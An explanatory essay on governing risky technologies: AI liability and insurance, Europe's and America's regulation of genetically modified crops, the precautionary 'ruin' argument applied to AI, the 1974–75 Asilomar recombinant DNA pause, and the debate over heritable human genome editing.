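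Slower harms are much harder to trace. If some teenagers lose the habit of thinking through problems because a chatbot does it for them, the change won't be visible in any single conversation, and by the time researchers study it, there may be no comparison group of teenagers who don't use chatbots. Researchers would disagree about average effects and causes, as they have about social media, and courts would add little unless a company had lied about what it knew.

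The families of dead or injured users can sue, and have, so the second condition mostly holds for chatbots. Chatbot companies vary in solvency. OpenAI and Google could pay many awards like K.G.M.'s, but a smaller company can attract millions of young users and then fail before the first verdict. Insurance does not always cover the damages. A Delaware court ruled in March 2026 that Meta's insurers did not have to cover damages in the social media cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026).

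All three conditions could fail in a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help. Investigators might never learn which system the attacker used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Many of the victims would be dead, and in the worst cases no court would be left to hear a claim. The damage would also exceed any company's assets.

A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million a year would cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would be well worth the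 money for the public.

### Insurance and near misses

One proposed remedy is to require developers of advanced AI to buy liability insurance before they release a system. Developers would pay for risk every year through their premiums, and insurers, with their own money at stake, would have reason to inspect developers' safety work and charge careless ones more. A start-up that could not get insurance would be unable to release its product, which would prevent it from harming people and then going bankrupt before compensating them. American law already requires nuclear plant operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if a serious accident occurs, though in exchange it caps their liability.

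Liability insurance looks workable for chatbot harms, since insurers will soon have plenty of claims from which to calculate premiums. It is much less promising for catastrophes, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from and their capital is limited. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a $10 trillion disaster has reason to ignore losses beyond what it could pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, because they cannot collect damages after the worst disasters. In the example above, $900 million of the expected yearly harm falls on other people. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing an accident that does $500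 million of damage. If the court adds $18 billion in punitive damages whenever that accident happens, the company's expected cost rises by $900 million a year (18 billion ÷ 20), and the $300 million safeguard becomes worth buying. A company worth $1 trillion could pay, and Weil would require insurance so that smaller companies could too.

The proposal would be hard for courts to apply because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and such estimates varied widely in Freitas-Groff's exercise. The award in the example is also 36 times the actual damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, although it has let courts consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did cause.

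Weil's method also works only for dangers that cause small accidents before a catastrophe. If the same safeguards prevent small accidents and catastrophes, making small accidents expensive will reduce both. A danger that causes no small accidents first would never lead to a lawsuit, so the company would have no added reason to guard against it. Even when a near miss occurs, the company may be the only one to notice. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents, like those in California and New York, would give courts some of the evidence Weil's proposal needs.

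## Genetically modified crops and the cost of precaution

Courts can do little about a harm too large for any company to pay for. Governments could instead make developers show that a product is safe before releasing it, which is roughly what Europe has required of GM crops since 1990. European farmers have planted very few of these crops, and opponents of early AI laws often cite this as a warning.

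### Precaution, process and product

The European requirement reflects the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong form. The best-known weak version comes from a declaration that governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Governments can act early but still weigh the cost.

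The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that nobody should take an action that might cause severe and widespread harm without near-certainty that it is safe. In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, who want looser rules for GM crops, criticise an even stricter version, in which regulators refuse approval unless they can guarantee zero risk. Nobody can guarantee that for any food, so a regulator who applied this version literally would approve nothing.

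Regulators must decide which products need proof of safety, as well as how much proof to demand. Process-based rules cover a product because of how it was made, while product-based rules cover it because of what it is or does. Suppose two wheat plants resist the same fungus because they carry the same DNA sequence, but one came from crossbreeding and the other from a laboratory. A process-based rule covers only the laboratory plant, while a product-based rule treats both alike. Canada has a product-based system, in which regulators assess any plant with a trait that is new to the country and could affect safety, even if the plant came from ordinary breeding.

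### Europe's rules and the halt in approvals

The European directive of 1990 was process-based, meaning that anyone who wanted to release an organism made with recombinant DNA needed permission, whatever its traits. L. Val Giddings, a former American regulator who later worked for the biotechnology industry's trade association, argues in CNAS's *Biotech Matters* (2024) that the use of this method "tells regulators nothing helpful" about risk.

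Approvals stopped after October 1998, amid protests over GM food. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. They could do this with their votes under existing law.

Sources disagree about when the EU's halt on GM approvals ended. Lubieniechi and colleagues date the halt from 1999 to 2003, which matches the period that a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel examined. But that period ended in August 2003 because the panel was set up then, and the EU approved nothing until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. In practice the halt lasted about five and a half years.

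The United States had brought the WTO case in May 2003 against what its trade representative called an "illegal, non-science based moratorium" (Jasanoff 2008, *Trading Uncertainties*). The panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. It declined to decide whether GM products in general were safe, but found that several countries' separate bans lacked a proper risk assessment. Lubieniechi and colleagues overstate these findings when they write that the WTO found no evidence for the EU's claims about risk.

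Approvals have remained rare since the halt ended. The EU's food safety agency assesses each application, and then the member states vote. Approval at that stage requires the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. Since 2000, the EU has approved only one GM crop for cultivation, a potato whose approval took 13 years. Its developer, BASF, withdrew it after two years. Farmers in Spain and Portugal still grow an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998.

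### The American approach

The United States had set out its policy in 1986, four years before the European directive. The policy divided GM products among three existing agencies, which were to apply existing laws and judge them by their characteristics. By 2015 American regulators had approved more than 100 GM crops with a single engineered trait, compared with fewer than 40 in the EU, according to Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025).

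American rules were less product-based than the policy suggested. The Department of Agriculture relied on its powers over plant pests, so it regulated a GM plant if the developer had used DNA from a pest, such as the soil bacterium that many laboratories used to carry genes into plants. In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts made a weedkiller-tolerant bluegrass using a "gene gun" and no pest DNA, and the department concluded that it had no authority over the grass. In 2020 the department adopted rules based more on plants' traits, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024.

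### The 2018 ruling and the 2026 reform

The EU replaced its directive in 2001 but kept the process-based trigger. The new directive exempted older ways of causing mutations because breeders had used them safely for decades. In these methods, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which change the DNA at random, and keep any useful plants that result.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer, targeted techniques such as CRISPR did not share the exemption from GMO rules given to older methods of causing random mutations. Relying on the precautionary principle, it reasoned that the risks of the newer techniques might resemble those of inserting foreign genes. A plant with one small, deliberate change therefore needed a full assessment, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations could go on sale without GMO approval. Johnathan Napier, a British plant scientist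 who was testing edited crops, said the ruling would "hinder European innovation", according to IATP, an American farm policy group that had urged the EU to regulate such products.

The ruling was also hard to enforce. An inspector cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA is identical. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the law was "not fit for the purpose" for some of these plants, and it proposed a new one in 2023. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) followed on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, it entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

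The regulation creates two categories of edited plants. Category 1 covers plants that nature or ordinary breeding could also have produced. To qualify, a plant can have at most 20 genetic changes for each basic set of its chromosomes. A targeted change can replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or delete any number. Once officials have verified that a plant qualifies, the law treats it as conventional, except that its seed needs a label and organic farmers cannot use it. All other edited plants are in category 2 and stay under an adapted version of the GMO rules, and member states can still ban their cultivation.

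The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* is only partly right to describe the new system as regulating the final plant rather than the process, as a comparison of five plants shows.

| Plant | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Drought-tolerant mutant from radiation | Exempt | Exempt |
| Drought-tolerant plant with one small edit | Full GMO rules | Conventional, after verification |
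| Weedkiller-tolerant plant from ordinary breeding | Exempt | Exempt |
| Weedkiller-tolerant plant with one small edit | Full GMO rules | Adapted GMO rules |
| Plant with a gene from an unrelated species | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules |

Only the edited one of the two weedkiller-tolerant plants needs authorisation, even though the two could be identical and the regulation's preamble accepts that such plants can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". The regulation also keeps the existing rules for plants with foreign genes, on the ground that nothing indicates a need to change them. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that there is still no equivalent route for edited animals or microbes.

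Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the EU's new rules on these techniques the most radical change to its regulation of GM organisms in three decades. Campaigners have not accepted the change, and in October GMWatch's *Review 606* was still reporting disputes over the new rules in both Britain and the EU.

### The safety record

The most thorough review of GM crops is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little, and found no pattern suggesting that GM food caused disease. It also found no conclusive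 evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. However, weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkillers were a serious problem for farmers. The committee also acknowledged that subtle or slow effects on health are hard to detect.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2019, an EU-funded project reported no harmful effects in rats fed a GM maize for two years. Lubieniechi and colleagues count 4,485 risk assessments by national regulators since 1992, all of which concluded that the approved crops were no riskier than comparable conventional ones. Many of these assessments cover the same crops in different countries and draw on the developers' data, so the number of independent tests is much smaller.

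The National Academies committee also recommended that the amount of testing for a new plant depend on its novelty and possible hazards, whatever method produced it. The committee's findings don't show that every future GM crop will be safe. A developer could put a gene for a toxin or an allergen into a food plant, and regulators using this product-based approach would be right to block it.

### What the delay cost

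American farmers grew GM crops on more than 70 million hectares in 2013. Kenneally and O'Farrell put the EU's total below 100,000 hectares, which is probably too low, since an industry-backed count for that year gives nearly 150,000. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* puts the American area at almost 600 times the European one. The United States has about 1.4 times as much cropland, so by that estimate the share of its cropland under GM crops was more than 400 times as high.

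The area that farmers did not plant with GM crops is a poor measure of what Europe lost. According to Lubieniechi and colleagues, crop productivity rose by 7% in the EU and 38% in the United States between 1995 and 2019, but the two differed in many ways besides their use of GM seed. The National Academies committee found no sign that GM crops had changed how fast American yields were rising. *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2023), by the economists Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender, provides better evidence by comparing crops and countries before and after GM seed became available. Hansen and Wingender found that GM crops raised yields, especially in poorer countries, and that bans had limited the worldwide gain to about a third of its potential.

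Strict rules also favoured large companies. Lubieniechi and colleagues write that the cost of approval rose above $100 million, but the industry survey they cite includes discovery and development costs. Approval accounts for less than half of the survey's total. Multinational companies developed 89% of the plants approved in Canada and 90% of those approved in Argentina. Canada's product-based system therefore did not prevent concentration, perhaps because a company that wants to sell grain worldwide also needs approval in its export markets.

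Europeans may have been willing to accept some of the losses from precaution. Leonelli's *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks* draws a broad contrast between American regulation, which relies on scientific evidence, and EU regulation, which considers what risks a society finds acceptable. But Europe imports large amounts of GM maize and soya to feed its livestock, so it has accepted much of the technology while preventing its own farmers from using it.

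### Golden Rice

The most emotional argument about the harm caused by precaution concerns Golden Rice, which Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced in 2000. They added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

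Regulators in the Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and in 2021 became the first in the world to approve it for planting. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permits, citing a lack of scientific consensus on safety.

Potrykus blames regulation for most of the delay to Golden Rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. They assumed that the rice could have been available from the early 2000s.

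The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute this. They argue that the rice was not ready, and that breeders were still struggling to get good yields from it. The International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported in 2014 that the rice had yielded less in field trials than comparable local varieties. Indian researchers later found that in one version the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, leaving the plant stunted and pale.

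Both explanations are partly true. Regulators assess each insertion of DNA separately, so a developer who picks a bad one must repeat much of the process, and strict rules make technical mistakes more expensive. But the estimate of 1.4 million years attributes the whole decade's delay to opposition, when poor plants caused some of it. The 2024 ruling is a clearer example of precaution causing delay, because by then regulators had approved a version that the breeders considered ready.

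Taleb and colleagues reject the humanitarian argument altogether. They point out that vitamin supplements and fortified food are alternatives, and criticise researchers for testing Golden Rice on Chinese children without adequate consent. These are reasonable objections to particular claims for the rice, but supplements and fortified food, though cheaper, help only the children who receive them.

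### The lesson for AI

*Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay for AI Pulse with the subtitle "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens by describing how genetic modification, a long-awaited technology, reached the market. Public and private money had paid for a generation of research, and most scientists considered the products safe, but some commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe. The same description would fit AI, but similar circumstances don't show that similar rules would have similar effects.

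*Can AI regulators learn from the life sciences?* (2021), by the law firm Bristows, argues that the EU wrote its GM directives too early, when the dangers were theoretical, and ended up burdening precise editing while exempting crops produced by random mutation. The history supports part of this. A definition written in 1990, before CRISPR existed, still determined how judges treated a new technique in 2018, and changing that result will have taken Europe another ten years.

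But the United States acted even earlier than Europe and approved far more crops, so acting early was probably not the main cause. Two other features of the European system explain more. Only new legislation could change what triggered regulation, and governments could use a vote to stall an application after scientists had finished assessing it.

Australia's experience also suggests that the trigger matters less than how easily officials can adjust it. Its strict, process-based Gene Technology Act 2000 prohibits all work with GM organisms outside authorised categories. But regulations under the Act define what counts as a GM organism, and in 2019, a year after the European ruling, the government used them to exempt the simplest gene edits without a new Act.

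Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, thinks a process trigger is an advantage and recommends the Australian law as a model for AI in health care. The law covers research as well as finished products, so an independent regulator can watch a risk develop. Yusoff argues that the EU's AI Act mostly treats AI as a product, sorts it by intended use and leaves many developers to assess themselves. A fertility app can change risk category depending on whether its stated purpose is conception or contraception. A tool that takes notes for a doctor may count as minimal risk even if it writes false information into a patient's record.

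These are good criticisms of categories based on what a company says its product is for, but they are weaker reasons to require a licence to use a method. Australia's regulator deals with a fairly small number of laboratories and companies, whereas millions of people build software with AI, and most of that software is harmless. An independent regulator could examine the riskiest systems without licensing everyone else.

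The AI Act is also less open to the GM criticism than the draft that Bristows was discussing. That draft listed the programming techniques that counted as AI, and the final law replaced the list with a description of what AI systems do. Duties under the Act still depend partly on method. An employer who ranks job applicants with a machine-learning system has duties that an employer using a fixed, hand-written formula does not, even if both reject the same people.

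The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) objects to framing the decision as a choice between acting early and waiting, because that framing assumes legislators get only one attempt. So far the EU has revised its AI rules much faster than its GM rules, and the first major amendment to the AI rules came about two years after their adoption.

### Are compute thresholds process-based?

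Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation (compute). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds are process-based in form, because they depend on how a developer made the model. Like the GM rules, they are hard to check by inspection, because an examiner who has only the finished model cannot easily tell how much compute went into it.

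Compute thresholds for AI track risk more closely than the trigger for the GM rules does. The use of recombinant DNA is a poor guide to whether a potato is dangerous, but training compute is a useful guide to what a model can do, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The European threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. The Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the number without a new law.

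Compute could still become a poor guide. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as much two years later, well below the European line. The threshold would then miss some capable models while covering others that had become ordinary and proved safe. A compute threshold therefore makes sense for choosing which models to test, provided officials keep revising it and base any further restrictions on the test results.

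### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues think critics of GM regulation make a basic mistake about probability by weighing harms against benefits. Such weighing is sensible for harms that stay local, but they argue that it fails for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

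They add that small risks accumulate. If each trial of a technology has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, the chance of surviving one trial is 99.9%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 37%. If the trials continue indefinitely, the chance of survival falls towards zero.

The arithmetic is correct, and it shows again why a record free of catastrophe is limited evidence of safety when only survivors can report it. The argument applies to GM crops only if three premises hold.

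The first claim is that a GM crop could cause ruin at all. Taleb and colleagues argue that it could because modified plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones, farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas, and engineered changes skip the long local testing that traditional varieties went through. By contrast, they consider nuclear accidents local if societies use nuclear power on a small scale.

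GM crops do escape control. In 2000, GM maize that American regulators had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. But a crop can spread without causing ruin, and Taleb and colleagues don't explain how one could end civilisation. They think it is enough to show that harm could spread worldwide. Much ordinary farming would fail that test too. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the country's conventionally bred hybrids shared the same weakness. Seed companies replaced the hybrids, and the harvest recovered the following year. Growing one variety everywhere is dangerous because the plants are so alike, and that danger calls for limits on uniformity.

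The next premise is that the risk per trial does not shrink. If testing and experience halved the risk after every trial, starting from 0.001, the risks would add up to at most 0.002, so the chance of surviving even an endless series of trials would be at least 99.8%. Regulators learn from earlier crops, but nobody knows how quickly that reduces a risk that has never been observed.

The third premise is that refusing the technology carries no risk of ruin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option could lead to some catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine "a deceitful strategy" and compare it to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They are right that going without GM crops is very unlikely to end humanity. On their own terms, the loss from going without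 would be finite, and avoiding even a small but real risk of ruin would justify it. The case against GM crops therefore depends almost entirely on the first premise, which is weak. Taleb and colleagues themselves accept that people can treat some risks as practically zero.

### The same argument applied to AI

The first premise is more plausible for advanced AI than for genetically modified crops. Many leading AI researchers, and the heads of several companies, have said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, whereas few plant scientists say anything similar about genetically modified crops. Software can also spread faster than seed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and thousands of businesses may rely on a single model and be affected by the same faults.

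The assumption of independent trials fits AI badly, because developers train their systems in similar ways. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual method is dangerous and gives each new system a 1% chance of causing ruin, and a 90% chance that it carries no such risk. The first system's risk is 0.001, as before. But the chance of surviving 1,000 systems is about 90%, compared with 37% if the trials were independent, because there is a 90% chance that none of the systems carries the risk. If the method is dangerous, there is a 50% chance of ruin within the first 69 systems. Finding out early whether the method is safe would therefore help much more than reducing the number of systems from 1,000 to 500. The risk could also grow from one system to the next as developers make them more capable, in which case the simple formula would underestimate it.

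Forgoing AI might carry its own risk of ruin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advanced AI adds a risk of 0.001 a year but would remove other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that together carry a risk of 0.0015 a year. Over 1,000 years, humanity's chance of survival would be 37% with AI and 22% without it. Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help with this choice, because ruin is possible either way. Someone has to estimate the two probabilities, which is the kind of weighing that Taleb and colleagues wanted to avoid. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If a ten-year delay made AI much safer, the added risk from the other dangers during the delay would be only about 1.5% in this example.

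A country that refuses AI may also remain exposed to its risks. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what campaigners for an AI pause can learn from the GM protests, points out that European governments could set their own policy on GM crops without a treaty, whereas controlling AI may require an international agreement. Refusing GM crops spared Europe any local side effects of growing them. But if the crops did carry a risk of global ruin, Europeans would have faced it anyway, because farmers elsewhere were growing 190 million hectares of them by 2019.

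## Research pauses and bans in genetic engineering

Europe's halt on GM crop approvals had the force of law only within Europe. A quarter of a century earlier, eleven American biologists with no legal power had asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, every scientist complied. Supporters of a pause in AI development often cite that success. Sceptics can cite the scientist who edited human embryos in 2018, although leading figures in the field had agreed that nobody should.

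### The letter of 1974

The pause began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biologist at Stanford. His laboratory had joined bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, and was going to put the result into living *E. coli*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reports that a scientist named Robert Pollack heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that an escaped strain might spread cancer. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

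By 1973 Boyer and Cohen's technique had made such work easy enough for many laboratories. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the American government, to study the dangers. The academy appointed a committee under Berg, whose members included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

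1. Giving bacteria genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics that such bacteria did not already carry.
2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell, such as the small rings of bacterial DNA called plasmids.

The letter asked for care, but not a halt, in a larger class of experiments that joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the NIH to commission guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who complied knew roughly when scientists would reconsider the matter. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

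According to Grace, the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the moratorium had universal support in practice, even though many scientists objected to it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence shows only that no violation came to light. Scientists also had fairly little temptation to violate the moratorium, because the conference was only seven months away and laboratories had plenty of other work.

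### Matching containment to risk

About 140 people (150 by some accounts) came to Asilomar in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and more than a tenth were journalists. The organisers expected no consensus and hoped to avoid a vote. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin told the scientists what they and their universities might owe if a recombinant microbe hurt someone. Grace reports that the talk frightened many of them into wanting some rules. The next day they insisted on voting and backed the organisers' recommendations by a large majority. Watson and Cohen were among the few who voted against.

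The central idea of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Its four levels combined physical containment, which keeps microbes inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which uses microbes that can hardly survive outside it. The statement also listed some experiments that no available precautions made safe enough.

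| Level of risk | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals in bacteria | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, the safest available microbes |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened microbes |
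| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resist another useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treated waste, weakened microbes that have passed rigorous tests |
| Deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes | None considered adequate |

An example with invented numbers shows why the scientists trusted weakened microbes so much. Suppose a microbe escapes the laboratory in 1 experiment in 1,000, and a weakened strain then has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of surviving. If the two barriers fail independently, only 1 experiment in a billion leads to a surviving escape. But if the strain's true chance of survival were 1 in 1,000, surviving escapes would be a thousand times as common as expected. Grace notes that the disabled *E. coli* developed after the conference did prove hardier than its makers believed.

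The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, but the NIH paid for most of the work in the field, and other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules. Most companies followed them voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress.

The voluntary pause held for seven months among academics, but within three years commercial and scientific rivalry was testing the rules that replaced it. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing with a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene, had used a plasmid before the NIH certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The next year the Harvard group flew to a British military laboratory to work on the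 human insulin gene, because the guidelines required the strictest containment for that work. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first. Stephen Hall tells this story in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987).

### The dispute in Cambridge and the loosening of the rules

The month the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory to do some of the riskier experiments that they permitted. After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed either of the two highest levels of physical containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by another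 three months.

Meanwhile a board of residents studied the question. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and none had done research in biology. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. Its members agreed that the research should continue under the NIH guidelines, with local additions such as compulsory training and a city oversight committee. In February 1977 the council rejected Mayor Alfred Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and made the board's recommendations law, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

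Witnesses disagree about how the scientists' self-imposed pause affected the public. Berg thought it earned trust because the people raising the alarm had the most to gain from continuing. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that many people took it as an admission of guilt. Both effects are plausible, and a company that paused its AI work might also meet with both trust and suspicion.

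The federal guidelines were strict at first and easy to change, as the Asilomar statement had recommended. Johnson sets out the steps:

- In December 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines and added a procedure for revising them. It had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public. The NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.
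- In January 1980 it lowered the containment required for some experiments with K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether. About 80% of all studies used that strain.
- In April 1982 it adopted another revision, after the committee had voted 17–3 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, had proposed making them voluntary.

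Most of the work was therefore free of the guidelines seven years after the letter, whereas European gene-edited crops have had to wait for new legislation. Congress nearly took control of the American rules from the NIH. In 1977 members proposed licensing laboratories and a total moratorium, and two major bills passed committee, but neither reached a full House or Senate vote. If either had passed, officials might have needed another law to loosen the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

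### Grace's comparison with AI

Katja Grace studied whether Asilomar was a good precedent for work on AI risk. She chose six features that seem to make that work unlikely to succeed: the danger is new, few leading scientists are worried about it, predicting it takes complicated reasoning, the precautions are useful only if the danger is real, people get little feedback on whether the precautions work, and they have to act at least fifteen years ahead.

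Asilomar shared four of these features to a fair degree. The organisms would be new, though diseases and introduced species gave some indication of what they might do. The arguments about risk drew on several sciences and much guesswork. Most of the precautions had little other use, with the important exception of better laboratory safety. Nobody wanted to learn about the risks by releasing a dangerous microbe.

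Asilomar differed from the AI work of 2015 on the other two features. Many of the best molecular biologists were worried, and the experiments that worried them were already possible. Grace found little sign that anyone at the conference was preparing for dangers more than a few years away.

AI has since come to resemble the Asilomar case more closely in both respects. Prominent AI researchers now lead many of the warnings, and the 2023 pause letter concerned systems that companies might start training within months. But the two cases now differ more in commercial involvement. Very few companies had a stake in recombinant DNA in 1975, and Grace reports that Berg believed the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research.

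Whether Asilomar succeeded depends on what it was for. It produced rules, ended the moratorium and improved habits in laboratories that had grown careless. But it probably prevented no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Distillations magazine reported that Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as "a silly emotional response". Watson's judgement relies on hindsight. A short delay to check a danger can be reasonable even if the danger later proves imaginary, and several of the scientists who asked for the delay had thought the danger improbable all along.

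It is harder to say what the biologists would have done if the danger had looked worse. Grace notes that they wanted to continue their research and avoid outside regulation, and that some believed nobody should ever restrict science. They also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can accept a brief delay to a few experiments, but it is much weaker evidence that they would abandon a promising field, which is closer to what some campaigners want from AI developers.

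### Heritable genome editing

In early 2015, after CRISPR had made it practical to edit human embryos, two groups of scientists called for restraint. One, writing in *Nature*, wanted researchers to stop modifying the DNA of human embryos, eggs and sperm. The other, which included Berg and Baltimore, wrote in *Science* that scientists should discourage any attempt to produce a child with edited DNA while discussion continued. That December, the organisers of an international summit convened by the American, British and Chinese academies declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with such attempts until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus".

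The 1974 letter had asked for a meeting within months, but the 2015 statement set no date and named nobody to decide whether society had reached a consensus. It also allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue, which steadily made it easier to produce a baby from an edited embryo.

In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. A third child was later born from an edited embryo. He had broken Chinese rules, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

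Other researchers had known about the project. Matthew Porteus, a geneticist at Stanford, said he had told He Jiankui not to do it. Berg had stopped after a similar conversation, but He Jiankui went ahead, and none of those who knew alerted the authorities in time. Partly for that reason, Vermeer (2024) calls this a failure of governance in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND.

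The episode also split the scientists who had led the earlier pause. In March 2019 Berg and 17 others called for a worldwide moratorium, under which countries would agree not to approve any births from edited embryos for a fixed period, but Baltimore opposed one. National academies and the World Health Organization later published reports that listed conditions for any future use, but Vermeer notes that neither strictly recommended a moratorium.

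The argument over heritable editing revived in May 2025, when three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, several American start-ups announced that they would work on it. One of them, Preventive, had raised $30 million and said it would not attempt a birth unless research showed that editing was safe. Congress had already blocked such a birth in practice by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for one, though a company could still look for a country with weaker rules.

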